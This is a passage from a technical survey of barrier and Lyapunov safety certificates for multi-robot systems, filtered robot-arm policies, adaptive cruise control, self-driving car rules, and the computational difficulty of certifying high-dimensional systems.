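A thousand robots with six state variables each have a joint state of 6,000 numbers, far more than any verifier described so far can handle. But collisions happen between pairs, so the safety constraint can be applied to each pair separately. Suppose two robots approach along a line and must stay at least 0.5 metres apart. With h equal to the gap minus 0.5 and γ = 2, their closing speed may be at most 2h, and each robot can be allowed half of that. When they are one metre apart, each may approach at up to 0.5 m/s. Neither needs to know the other's plan, and both can ignore robots too far away to matter.

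Li Wang, Aaron Ames and Magnus Egerstedt developed this division in the 2010s and tested it on wheeled robots whose original controllers were designed to steer them into one another. Their proof depends on every robot satisfying its share of the constraint.

In 2021, Zengyi Qin, Kaiqing Zhang and colleagues replaced the hand-written barrier with a neural network. All agents use the same network. It takes an agent's own state and those of its neighbours, and combines the neighbours' states regardless of their number or order, so it stays the same size however many agents there are. Training used 8 agents, and the simulations used up to 1,024.

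This result does not prove safety over all states, because the training enforced the barrier conditions at samples and no verifier checked the states in between. Dawson and colleagues describe it as provably safe control of more than 1,000 agents, which is too generous if it means such a proof. Songyuan Zhang, Fan and colleagues later flew a swarm of small drones with a similar certificate, which tested the method with real sensors and motors but far fewer agents.

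### Filters around vision-language-action models

A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the sponge into the basket", and outputs movements for a robot arm. A safety filter requires the locations of obstacles, but not a proof about this model.

In *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a second AI model names the most important obstacle in the scene. A detector finds that object in the image, a depth camera turns it into a cloud of points, and a program fits the smallest ellipsoid around them. The filter's barrier function measures the separation between this ellipsoid and another around the robot's hand.

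The theorem guarantees that the hand never touches the obstacle if each ellipsoid completely encloses its object. But to remove stray measurements, the program discards the 20% of points farthest from the obstacle's centre before it fits the ellipsoid. The discarded points may belong to a real part of the object, such as a handle, in which case the theorem no longer applies.

In 1,600 simulated episodes, the filter raised the collision-free rate from 17.1% to 68.9% for π0.5, a widely used vision-language-action model. Task success also rose, from 57.8% to 67.5%, because the unfiltered arm often knocked over objects that then got in its way. On the longest tasks, however, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to perception errors and to parts of the arm that the filter did not cover. They also ran the filter on a real arm but report no success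 rates.

Later filters protect more of the robot. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) covers the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids and tracks the obstacle as it moves. In simulation, the filter reduced collisions from 65.6% to 27.3% of episodes and raised the share that finished the task without a collision from 29.4% to 50.4%. On a small physical arm, the robot touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but with only 16 episodes, the true contact rate with the filter could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 46%.

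*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) builds a barrier function h for the whole scene by solving Poisson's equation, with h set to zero on every obstacle and given a chosen negative curvature in the free space. Between walls at 0 and 1, for example, h″ = −2 gives h = x(1 − x), which is positive everywhere between them. The filter applies the barrier condition at points spread over the whole arm, and enlarges the obstacles by the spacing between the points so that no obstacle can pass between them. When the robot picks up an object, the program adds points around it too.

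In simulation, this filter raised the collision-free rate from 23.1% to 91.2%. Its guarantee holds only if the cameras never underestimate an obstacle and the motors accurately follow the commanded velocities. Wilkinson and colleagues also ran the filter on a real robot arm among moving obstacles and people.

### Safe, but unable to finish

In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) give the clearest hardware evidence of how filtering affects task completion. They tested a filter designed by Hu and colleagues on a Franka arm, with an obstacle that always blocked the direct path. The robot collided in every unfiltered attempt and in no filtered one. Each entry below gives the percentage of 20 attempts in which the robot finished its task.

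| Model and task | No filter | Filter | Filter and varied training |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, sponge into basket | 30% | 5% | 65–75% |
| π0.5, close a drawer | 45% | 5% | 75–90% |
| GR00T N1.5, sponge into basket | 35% | 40% | 75% |
| GR00T N1.5, close a drawer | 70% | 40% | 70–90% |

The filter pushed the arm into positions that were missing from the human demonstrations, and the model often failed to continue the task from there. Huang and colleagues then trained on the same number of demonstrations but varied the paths, some with obstacles and some without. This restored most of the lost performance. The filter was still needed, because with varied training alone, π0.5 avoided collisions in only 65–80% of attempts at the sponge task with familiar obstacles and 35–50% with unfamiliar ones.

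The 240 filtered attempts summarized in the table contained no collisions. If they were independent and equally risky, the true collision rate would be at most about 1.2%, with 95% confidence. The robot avoided collisions much more reliably than in simulation, probably because each scene contained one obstacle that the cameras could find easily. The paper's theorem shows that adding demonstrations closer to what the filtered robot will encounter brings the whole training set closer too, but nobody can check in advance whether the new demonstrations will be closer. The theorem does not guarantee safety or task success.

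Some hazards, such as spilling the contents of an open bag, can't be described by a simple shape. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a barrier function for this hazard, learned from a robot's experience of pulling the bag. An unfiltered sequence of movements always lifted the bag and spilled its contents, while a filter that switches to a backup controller barely let the robot move the bag. Trials with a learned policy covered three starting conditions, with 20 attempts at each. The only definition of "unsafe" is the one the network learned, so there is no separate geometric definition of safety that a theorem could guarantee.

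### Tasks that require contact

The barrier functions above keep the robot away from objects, but a robot has to press on objects to polish a surface or insert a peg. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* why a single smooth certificate often fails for tasks like these. The equations of motion change abruptly when the robot touches, sticks or slides, so a function that decreases in free motion may increase after contact. Engineers may need a separate certificate for each kind of contact and a proof that covers the switches between them.

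Safety also no longer depends on position alone. If an arm and a surface together give way by one millimetre for every 50 newtons, a position error of 0.2 mm changes the force by 10 newtons. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend controllers that yield under pressure, together with explicit force limits. Some designs add an *energy tank*, an allowance that shrinks as the robot puts energy into its surroundings. Once the tank is empty, the robot cannot push any further, but even a small allowance can produce a damaging peak force if the robot releases it in a brief impact.

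Closing a drawer also involves sustained contact, but Huang and colleagues' filter constrained only the distance to the obstacle, not how hard the robot pushed the drawer.

### Where the robot departs from the proof

Barrier proofs usually assume continuous updates, but Agarwal's program updates the obstacle's position only every quarter of a second, during which an obstacle moving at 50 mm/s travels 12.5 mm. A larger ellipsoid around the obstacle could cover that movement, but it would still jump at the next update, possibly onto the arm. On the Neural-Fly drone, computation and communication took at least 15 milliseconds and often 30. The Neural-Fly theorem does not include this delay, which O'Connell and colleagues list among the main limits on accuracy.

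State estimates also get worse outside the laboratory. Neural-Fly's mean error was 3.7 cm in the wind tunnel, with a steady wind of 15.1 km/h, and 7.5 cm outdoors, where it used satellite positioning in winds of up to 17 km/h. Gusts may explain part of the difference.

Neural-Fly's proof also puts no limit on the force the controller can request, although the drone's propellers can lift only 2.2 times its weight. In 2015, Galloway and colleagues accounted for such limits on MABEL by giving its controller a quadratic program that always kept torques within the motors' limits and relaxed the Lyapunov condition when necessary. The robot could still walk, but whenever the program relaxed the condition, V could fall too slowly or even rise, and the original theorem no longer applied.

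What happens when the optimization program has no solution matters even more for safety filters. Agarwal's implementation then executes the model's original action and records the event, so the filter gives no protection when the constraints conflict. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt gave their wheeled robots a braking controller for such cases. A robot arm could also brake, but that does not help if the obstacle is moving towards it.

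Finally, robots can obey every constraint and still get stuck. If two robots on the same line want to swap places, each filter slows its robot as the gap closes, and both stop at the minimum distance. Dawson and colleagues call this *deadlock*. Wang and his co-authors pushed all the robots slightly to the same side, so that they pass like people who both keep to the right. This works if there is room to pass. In a corridor too narrow for two robots, one of them has to back out, and a filter that makes only the smallest safe change to each movement will never cause it to do so.

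## What have they guaranteed in road vehicles?

Cruise control was one of the first applications of control barrier functions. *Adaptive cruise control* holds the speed the driver has chosen and slows down when a sensor, usually radar, detects a slower car ahead. These aims conflict whenever the chosen speed is higher than the lead car's, so the controller needs a rule for which takes priority. In a 2014 conference paper, Ames, Jessy Grizzle and Paulo Tabuada developed such a rule for a lead car moving at constant speed. Ames and colleagues later extended it to a lead car that accelerates and brakes.

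### Keeping a safe gap

An old rule of thumb asks drivers to leave a gap, in metres, of at least half their speed in kilometres per hour. With v in metres per second, that is 1.8v. If D is the gap, the barrier function is therefore

h = D − 1.8v.

Let the lead car's speed be w and the follower's acceleration a. Then dh/dt = w − v − 1.8a, and the condition dh/dt ≥ −h becomes

a ≤ (w − v + h)/1.8.

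The table applies this limit to a car travelling at 25 m/s.

| Gap | Lead car's speed | h | Limit on acceleration | Gap needed if brakes are limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 20 m/s | 5 | at most 0 | 49.8 m |
| 46 m | 20 m/s | 1 | brake at 2.2 m/s² or more | 49.8 m |
| 46 m | 15 m/s | 1 | brake at 5 m/s² or more | 85.5 m |

For passenger comfort, Ames and colleagues limit the controller's braking to a quarter of gravity, or 2.45 m/s², so the filter's optimisation has no solution in the last row. If the lead car holds 15 m/s, the follower can still slow down in time, but its gap will be up to 5.4 metres too short while it slows. If the lead car brakes at 2.45 m/s², it stops in 46 metres, but the follower needs 127 metres at the same braking rate. The follower starts only 46 metres behind, so it must exceed the comfort limit or crash.

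Ames and colleagues solve this with a refined barrier function, which gives the last column of the table. It assumes that both cars start braking now at their limits, taken here as 2.45 m/s², and requires a gap large enough to satisfy the 1.8-second rule at every moment until the follower stops. At 46 metres behind a car travelling at 20 m/s, the simple filter requires braking at 2.2 m/s², which is within the limit, but the refined function shows that the follower is already too close.

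In simulation, the refined controller began braking earlier and stayed within the gap and force limits. The proof assumes no reaction delay and a known limit on the lead car's braking. A related conference paper reports running the controllers on scale-model cars. *Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems* (2020) also tests its method on cruise control, using a barrier function that adapts to make the controller less cautious.

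Ames and colleagues treat lane keeping in the same way. A car about 1.8 metres wide in a 3.7-metre lane may drift up to 0.9 metres from the centre. If its sideways acceleration cannot exceed 0.3 g, a car drifting at 1 m/s needs 0.17 metres to stop drifting, so the controller must act before the car is 0.73 metres off centre. The proof assumes a constant forward speed and tyres whose grip grows in proportion to their slip. Ames and colleagues left combining lane keeping with cruise control to future work.

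### Waves in a line of cars

A controller can keep its own car safe and still make traffic worse. If a car slows by 6 mph and the car behind it slows by a little more, the next one may slow even more. A line of cars is *string stable* if disturbances shrink as they pass from car to car.

A common model of cruise control is

dv/dt = k₁(D − D₀ − Tv) + k₂(w − v),

where T is the desired time gap, D₀ the gap at standstill, and k₁ and k₂ set how strongly the car corrects errors in its gap and speed. Any positive values make one car settle behind a lead car with constant speed. The general conditions that Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025), in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, review show that string stability needs more:

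k₁T² + 2k₂T ≥ 2.

When the barrier filter's limit always sets the acceleration, k₁ and k₂ are both 1/1.8 and T is 1.8. The left side is then 3.8, so the line is string stable. But if the sensor's readings of the gap and relative speed arrive τ seconds late, the same calculation with this delay included shows that slow waves grow when τ exceeds 0.9 seconds, half the time gap. The barrier proof does not cover this, because it concerns one car and assumes no delay.

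### What the field tests found

In *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019) tested seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers. Each test car used its cruise control to follow a lead car driving set speed patterns, over more than 1,200 miles in total. Because the manufacturers' software is secret, the researchers fitted the model above, with a delay, to satellite measurements of position and speed. All seven cars were string unstable at both their shortest and longest following distances. Even without the delay, the fitted values give 0.30 to 0.89 on the left side of the condition, far below 2.

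A direct test of the result used seven identical cars following a lead car at 50 mph. When the lead car slowed by 6 mph, each follower braked harder than the one in front. The last car slowed by 25 mph, which took it below the system's minimum speed, so the cruise control switched off and the driver had to take over. Korbmacher and colleagues report the last car's slowdown as 19 mph, but that is the increase over the lead car's 6 mph. The slowdown grew by an average of about 23% per car, which a driver might hardly notice.

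The fitted model had predicted a milder slowdown, so it probably underestimated this car's instability. For the other six car models, the finding is based only on the fit. Lines of string-unstable cars can still damp some disturbances, as Gunter, Janssen and colleagues found in simulations of a string-unstable 2015 electric car in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (2019).

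Later tests mostly found the same instability. Korbmacher and colleagues describe a 2020 test at the AstaZero track in Sweden, where five cars from four manufacturers amplified disturbances and took 1.7 to 2.5 seconds to react. They also describe a 2021 test of ten cars in Hungary with the same outcome. On public roads, a line of seven cars covered almost 500 km, but groups of more than three or four became too unstable. *openACC. An open database of car-following experiments* (2020) introduces a database of 16 vehicles, 11 of them with commercial cruise control. An analysis of its data found that long time gaps could make a line string stable, whereas Gunter and colleagues found every setting unstable, so the effect of the setting seems to depend on the car.

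Whether people do better than cruise control is less clear. *Energy-based Assessment and Driving Behavior of ACC Systems and Humans Inside Platoons* (2023) analyses experiments in which human drivers damped speed changes that cruise control amplified. But in a well-known 2008 experiment, 22 people trying to drive steadily around a circular track created a traffic jam with no obstacle. Gunter and colleagues did not compare commercial systems with human drivers, and they accept that the systems might still be better.

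String stability is achievable. In a 2014 test of four cars, ordinary cruise control amplified disturbances, but the same cars damped them when they exchanged data by radio. *An Energy-Efficient Lyapunov-Based Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Controller for Electric Vehicles* (2026) reports that better string stability cut energy use by up to 38.5% in tests with a partly simulated line of cars. Few cars on the road can communicate like this. Without communication, a single controlled car smoothed the flow of 21 cars on a circular track, and the CIRCLES project later put 100 controlled cars on a motorway, some of them running a controller trained by reinforcement learning. Korbmacher and colleagues report that this controller improved traffic flow, but an experiment on one road does not prove that it would do so in general.

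### A safety rule for driving among other people

No one can guarantee that a car will never be in a crash, because a car boxed in on a motorway cannot avoid another that steers into it. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driving-technology company Mobileye, therefore aims for a weaker guarantee, that a self-driving car should never *cause* a crash. Its model, *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), gives mathematical definitions of five common-sense rules, including not hitting anyone from behind, not cutting in recklessly and taking care where visibility is poor.

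For a car with speed v behind one with speed w, the smallest safe gap is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B),

or zero if this is negative. Here ρ is the response time, a the most the rear car may accelerate during that time, b the least it must then brake, and B the most the front car will brake. With ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 m/s², a car at 25 m/s must stay 72 metres behind one at 20 m/s.

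If the gap falls below d, the rear car may accelerate at up to a for ρ seconds and must then brake at b or more until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The safety proof is by induction over time. When the gap first becomes unsafe it equals d, and the formula ensures that this response ends without a collision. The car is then either at a safe distance or standing still, and the argument repeats. The states from which the response avoids a crash therefore form a forward invariant set, like the states from which the cart could stop before the wall. As with run-time assurance, the planner that proposes the car's normal movements can be an unverified neural network.

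A car with several others nearby computes an acceleration limit for each of them and stays within the lowest. These limits cannot conflict because the rules never require a car to speed up. If the rules did, a car with a fast car behind it and a braking car ahead might have to speed up and slow down at the same time.

### Objections to the rule

The proof depends on what other drivers do. If the front car in the example brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops 5 metres sooner, and the car behind may hit it even though it followed the rules. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that assuming unlimited braking would mean treating every moving car as if it stood still, which raises the gap to 97 metres and makes normal traffic impossible. They want regulators to choose reasonable limits. This is a sensible way to assign responsibility, but safety also depends on how often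 real drivers exceed those limits, which the theorem does not cover and someone still has to measure.

The claim that accidents would end if everyone complied has the same weakness, because not everyone will comply. *Vision Zero* (2019) adapts the model to systems that assist human drivers, and its guarantees also hold when everyone follows the rules. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) interprets the model more narrowly, as a guarantee that a car will not cause a collision within the next one or two seconds.

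*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objects that Mobileye stated the equations of motion precisely but did not put the rules into a formal logic, so nobody could derive their consequences. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) partly answers this objection by expressing the model in the theorem prover KeYmaera X and proving that no collisions occur. The proof covers only motion along the lane, so changing lanes and crossing junctions need further proofs. The paper also translates the model into code that can check whether simulated cars behave as the proof assumes.

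The rule also requires the positions of the other cars. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose at least two independent sensing systems for every object. If each misses a dangerous object once in about 30,000 hours, both miss it at once only once in a billion hours, and roughly 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to test each system separately. This calculation is valid only if the failures are independent. Fog or an unusual vehicle could make both systems fail at the same time, and testing each system alone would not show how often that happens.

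### Slippery roads and spoken instructions

Friction between tyre and road is hard to know in advance, so some planners work with probabilities. A chance-constrained planner can require the car to stay in its lane with at least 90% probability over the next few seconds. But a planner that plans only one second ahead may enter an icy bend too fast, because nothing goes wrong within that second. Planning further ahead takes more computation.

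Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance*, separate the two horizons. They compute Ψ, the probability that the car will stay within its limits over a long horizon if a standard controller drives it, given the current estimate of the friction. The actual controller must then choose an input for which

E[next Ψ] ≥ Ψ − c(Ψ − 0.9), with c between 0 and 1,

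when the target is 90%. This is a barrier condition on a probability instead of a position. If Ψ is 0.95 and c is 0.1, the expected next value must be at least 0.945. The planner can then look only a short way ahead, because Ψ already accounts for the more distant future.

The theorem guarantees that the expected value of Ψ never falls below 0.9 if it starts above 0.9. This is an average, so Ψ could be 0.99 on half the drives and 0.81 on the other half. The guarantee also does not mean the car has a 90% chance of completing a whole journey, since each Ψ covers a limited time. Ψ also depends on the estimator's output, so if the estimator wrongly classifies the road as dry, the computed probability may be high just before the car slides.

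In simulations on icy roads, the method met the 90% target with both short and long planning horizons, while two other controllers met it only with the longer one. Wang and colleagues also used a large language model to turn a user's wishes into controller settings, including the limits of the safe set and the initial estimate of friction. When users asked for a gentler ride on ice, the average speed fell, for example from 8.4 to 6.9 m/s with Gemini 2.5 Flash. When users wrongly said the road was dry, measurements corrected the friction estimate from 0.8–0.9 to about 0.35, and the car stayed within its limits in 94% to 100% of runs.

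Those limits were loose. The main tests allowed the car to stray 3, 5 or 10 metres from the centre line, so a car in the next lane apparently counted as safe, whereas Ames and colleagues allowed 0.9 metres. The choice of limits matters even more when a language model makes it, because the theorem applies to whatever safe set the model specifies, even if that set doesn't match what the user meant.

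### What developers of driverless cars rely on

Mobileye proposed its model partly because proving safety by test mileage seemed infeasible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that human driving causes about one fatal accident per million hours and argue that the public will expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Testing for a rate of one per billion hours takes at least a billion hours, or 30 billion miles at 30 mph. For 95% confidence, the car would need to drive about 90 billion miles without a fatal accident. Any change to the software could require repeating the whole test.

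Developers have nevertheless made mileage a large part of their public evidence by measuring events that are more common than deaths. In 2025, researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, compared crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with those of human drivers in the same areas. They reported 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. This is strong evidence about injuries, but the distance is too short to establish how the death rates compare. At the average US rate of about 1.25 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have roughly an even chance of driving that far without a death.

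Waymo combines such data with simulation, track tests and engineering analysis in a *safety case*, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Aurora, which launched driverless trucks between Dallas and Houston in 2025, also published a safety report organised around a safety case. It says it surrounds its learned models with explicit rules, such as stopping at red lights. These rules resemble the constraints in a safety filter, but including a rule in the software does not prove that the truck will always obey it. Neither company's public safety case relies on a Lyapunov or barrier proof that covers the complete vehicle, including its cameras and neural networks, and the people around it.

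## Why are certificates hard to find in high dimension?

The largest formal proof for a neural controller described so far covered eight variables, while a camera image contains millions of numbers. Large systems may have no certificates, or the certificates may exist but take too much computation to find or check. For stability, mathematicians largely ruled out the first explanation in the 1950s.

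### Stable systems have Lyapunov functions

A *converse Lyapunov theorem* shows that a stable system has a Lyapunov function. *Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method* (Kellett, 2015) credits the main result to Jaroslav Kurzweil and José Luis Massera, who proved it almost simultaneously. If dx/dt = f(x), where f is continuous, and the target is asymptotically stable from every starting state, then there is a smooth function V that is zero at the target, positive elsewhere and strictly decreasing along every trajectory. The theorem holds for any finite number of state variables.

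The usual proof builds V out of the trajectories themselves:

V(x) = ∫₀^∞ α(|x(t)|) dt,

where x(t) is the trajectory that starts at x, and α is a function chosen to keep the integral finite. As the state moves, less of the integral remains, so V falls at the rate α(|x|). For dx/dt = −x + x³ with α(r) = r², the integral is V = −½ ln(1 − x²). This V falls at a rate of exactly x² and grows without limit as |x| approaches 1, so it covers the whole region of attraction.

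To use this formula, an engineer must already know the trajectory from every starting state, so the theorem gives little help in finding V.

### Finding and checking can both be hard

Ahmadi and Parrilo (2013) proved in *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations* that deciding asymptotic stability is strongly NP-hard for systems whose equations are cubic polynomials. A program that always gave the right answer in time polynomial in the size of the problem could also be used to solve a large family of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method. Most computer scientists believe no such program exists.

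The proof turns a logic puzzle into a dynamical system. In the puzzle, each variable is 0 or 1, and every group of three entries must contain exactly one 1. Let

p(x) = Σ xᵢ²(1 − xᵢ)² + Σ (sum of the entries in a group − 1)².

This polynomial is zero exactly at the solutions of the puzzle. An extra variable y turns it into V(x, y) = y⁴p(x/y), in which every term has degree four. The state (x, y) of our system moves downhill on V with velocity −∇V. If the puzzle has no solution, V is positive everywhere except at the origin, which proves that the system is stable. If the puzzle has a solution, V and its gradient are both zero at the corresponding point, so the system can rest there and never reach the origin. The system is therefore stable exactly when the puzzle has no solution.

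In this construction the candidate V is given, and the hard part is deciding whether it is positive. Checking a given polynomial can therefore be as hard as solving any of these puzzles. In practice, checking a certificate is still usually easier than finding one, so Abate and colleagues let a neural network guess the certificate and use exact reasoning only to check it.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and many real systems are easier. Ahmadi and Parrilo note that a program can quickly decide whether a polynomial system is exponentially stable near its target, because this depends only on the linear part of the equations. But the test covers only some neighbourhood of unknown size. Deciding whether a particular ball lies inside the region of attraction is again NP-hard for cubic systems, as is deciding whether a given class of controllers contains one that stabilises such a system.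 Vladimir Arnold conjectured that no algorithm, however slow, can decide stability for every polynomial system. Ahmadi and Parrilo knew of no proof either way.

Even in low dimension, a certificate may have to be complicated. Cubic systems with two variables may need Lyapunov polynomials of arbitrarily high degree. *On the Difficulty of Deciding Asymptotic Stability of Cubic Homogeneous Vector Fields* (2011) gives a system that has a suitable polynomial with all terms of degree 4 but none with all terms of degree 6, so a search that succeeds at one degree may fail at a higher one. Ahmadi and Parrilo conjectured that a polynomial certificate always exists for stable systems whose terms all have the same degree. *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field* (2026) refutes this with a cubic system in two variables. *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Polynomial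 Vector Field with Rational Coefficients* (2018) had already given a two-variable system, with terms of mixed degree, that has no polynomial certificate even in a small region around the target.

*A Converse Sum of Squares Lyapunov Result with a Degree Bound* (2012) proves that an exponentially stable polynomial system has a sum-of-squares Lyapunov function on a bounded region, and bounds its degree based on how fast the system converges.

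### How the cost grows

A program that tests every combination of ten values for each of n state variables needs 10ⁿ checks. At a billion checks per second, this takes about 17 minutes for 12 variables and about 3,000 years for 20.

A sum-of-squares search grows much more slowly. It looks for a matrix with one row for each product of variables of degree up to half the polynomial's. A quartic V needs a matrix with (n + 2)(n + 1)/2 rows, by the formula in *A Survey of Recent Scalability Improvements for Semidefinite Programming* (Majumdar, Hall and Ahmadi, 2019). If the dynamics are cubic, dV/dt has degree six and needs a larger matrix. The last row of the table uses n = 4,096, a common width for a language model's hidden state. The hidden state is the vector of activations that the network computes at a given layer for one token (a word or part of a word).

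| State variables | Grid points | Matrix side for a quartic V | Matrix side for dV/dt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 6 | 10 |
| 12 | 10¹² | 91 | 455 |
| 50 | 10⁵⁰ | 1,326 | 23,426 |
| 4,096 | 10⁴⁰⁹⁶ | 8,394,753 | about 11.5 billion |

The matrix of side 8,394,753 is symmetric, so a program could store only half of it, but that would still take about 280 terabytes. Majumdar and colleagues explain that most solvers compute and store large dense matrices like this at every step, so they run out of time and memory long before n reaches the thousands.

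For neural certificates, the verifier divides the region into boxes. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, bound the number of boxes their verifier may need. For a cube with sides of length 1, the basic bound is proportional to

(√n · K/δ)ⁿ,

where K limits how steeply the checked quantity can change and δ is the required accuracy. With K = 1 and δ = 0.1, the expression equals 200 for two variables, about 200 million for six and 3 × 10¹⁸ for twelve. Actual runs often need far fewer boxes, because the verifier stops dividing a box once it has settled it.

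The size of the network affects the amount of computation mainly through K. The true steepness of a network is rarely known, so the verifier uses an upper bound, which tends to get looser with every layer. A bound twice as high as necessary multiplies the worst-case number of boxes by 2ⁿ, which is 64 for six variables and 4,096 for twelve. Larger networks also make each box slower to process. If the verifier treats every ReLU neuron as a switch, m neurons can have up to 2ᵐ combinations of settings.

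Wei and colleagues reduce the computation by limiting the steepness of each layer, which also gives them bounds on the network's second and third derivatives. These bounds make the estimates improve faster as the boxes shrink, though the worst-case computation is still exponential in n. Their verifier can also report success when its upper and lower bounds are within δ of each other. A violation of up to δ might then remain, so the designer has to build in a margin of at least δ.

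*Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) reports that additional dimensions sharply increase the time and computing power needed both to generate training data and to verify the result.

### Thousands of dimensions can be easy

If dimension alone were the obstacle, large linear systems would be out of reach too. For dx/dt = Ax, the integral in the converse theorem becomes V = xᵀPx, where the matrix P solves

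AᵀP + PA = −I.

A linear system is stable exactly when its Lyapunov equation has a positive definite solution P. For n = 4,096 state variables, P has about 17 million entries and takes 134 megabytes. The work grows only as n³, so an ordinary computer can find and check P in minutes. The proof covers every state because checking that a matrix is positive definite covers all directions at once.

For much larger systems, P becomes too big to store. *On an integrated Krylov-ADI solver for large-scale Lyapunov equations* (2022) belongs to a line of research on approximating the solution of such equations by ZZᵀ, where Z is a tall, narrow matrix. With a million variables and 100 columns, Z needs 0.8 gigabytes, while P would need 8 terabytes. But the function |Zᵀx|² is zero in at least 999,900 independent directions, so it cannot serve as a Lyapunov function by itself. Engineers use such approximations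 mainly to simplify models.

*Numerical Verification of Affine Systems with up to a Billion Dimensions* (Bak, Tran and Johnson, 2018) checks whether linear systems with constant inputs enter an unsafe set before a deadline. Its largest example, a model of heat spreading through a solid, has a billion variables. The method computes only how the uncertain parts of the starting state affect the few outputs that define safety, rather than how every variable affects every other. This requires sparse equations, in which each variable depends directly on few others. The method also checks only selected instants and does not rigorously bound numerical errors, so it gives weaker assurance than a Lyapunov proof.

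The shape of the safe region affects how hard the problem is, even for linear systems. Ahmadi and Parrilo proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a linear system always stays inside a set defined by a quartic polynomial. High dimension therefore causes the most trouble when the equations are nonlinear, the variables all affect one another, or the proof must cover all of a complicated region.

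### Building a certificate from parts

Consider a row of machines whose states obey

dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + c(xᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ₊₁).

Let V be the largest |xᵢ|. With connection strength c = 0.4, the machine with the largest deviation returns towards zero at the rate |xᵢ|, while its two neighbours together push it away at no more than 0.8|xᵢ|. V therefore falls at a rate of at least 0.2V, however long the row. The same bound holds for nonlinear connections with the same limit on their strength. Each check involves only a machine and its neighbours, at most three variables, so a grid with ten points per variable needs about 4 million points for 4,096 machines instead of 10⁴⁰⁹⁶.

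With c = 0.6, the neighbours could push harder than the machine pulls back, so the proof fails. A row of four such machines is still stable, but a row of five is not. *Compositional certificates* like this V can therefore fail to prove the stability of stable systems with strong connections, and a system of stable parts can be unstable.

Programs can exploit the same structure. Majumdar and colleagues describe work in which splitting one large matrix condition into smaller ones made a search for Lyapunov functions of sparse linear systems up to 80 times faster. *Sparse sum-of-squares (SOS) optimization* (2018) found quadratic Lyapunov functions for chains of up to 50 cubic equations by summing terms that each involved only neighbouring variables. In 2023, Songyuan Zhang, Chuchu Fan and colleagues applied the compositional principle to neural certificates, training one for each subsystem of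 a network.

If the variables do not separate, a designer can replace the sum-of-squares condition with a stricter one that takes less computation to check. *DSOS and SDSOS Optimization* (2017) develops two such conditions. The simpler one requires each diagonal entry of the matrix representing the function to be at least as large as the other entries in its row combined, ignoring their signs. It rejects some valid functions. For example, x² + 4xy + 5y² = (x + 2y)² + y² is never negative, but its matrix has a 1 on the diagonal next to a 2. The researchers used the less strict condition to design a balancing controller for a humanoid robot model with 30 state variables and 14 inputs. Such conditions can also shrink the certified region considerably.

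### Building stability into the network

If a network F never increases the distance between two inputs, the system x(t+1) = 0.9F(x(t)) is contracting in any number of dimensions, and nobody has to search for a certificate. The designer only needs to limit how much each layer can stretch its input. In 2021, Max Revay, Ruigang Wang and Ian Manchester introduced a more flexible family of networks that remain contracting whatever weights training gives them.

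Requiring a system to be contracting excludes some useful behaviour. The effect of a contracting system's starting state eventually fades, so the system cannot act as a permanent memory. Limiting a controller's steepness is not enough to stabilise the machine it controls, because stability depends on the closed loop that the two form.

Wei and colleagues accept that limiting a network's steepness reduces what it can represent, but point out that any Lyapunov function can be scaled down to meet such a limit. But scaling alone does not reduce the computation needed for verification, because dividing V by 10 also divides the rate at which it falls by 10. The verifier then needs ten times the accuracy, and K/δ stays the same.

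### Protecting only a few outputs

Safety often depends on a few quantities, such as the distance to a wall. Suppose an output y must stay at or below 1 and obeys

dy/dt = u + z,

where u is the input and z is the combined effect of all the other variables. As in the earlier example with wind, the filter requires u ≤ γ(1 − y) − z. It has to handle only one inequality, even if thousands of variables contribute to z.

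The filter still requires the value of z or an upper bound on it. If the motor cannot produce an input below −2, the filter cannot hold y at the edge of the safe set once z exceeds 2. Even a filter that keeps y safe guarantees nothing about the other variables, which may grow until the motor can no longer counteract their effect on y. A proof for y therefore requires a bound on how much everything else can affect it.

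### What a reduced model leaves out

Engineers often replace a large model with a smaller one that keeps the directions in which the recorded states vary most. The discarded directions can look negligible and still determine whether the system is stable. Consider

dx/dt = −x + 2000z, dz/dt = −z + 0.002x.

Dropping z from the equations leaves dx/dt = −x, which V = x² proves stable. The variable z is also stable by itself. But if the full system starts with z = x/1000, both variables grow as eᵗ. Along this trajectory x accounts for 99.9999% of the squared length of the state, so z would look negligible in a summary of the data.

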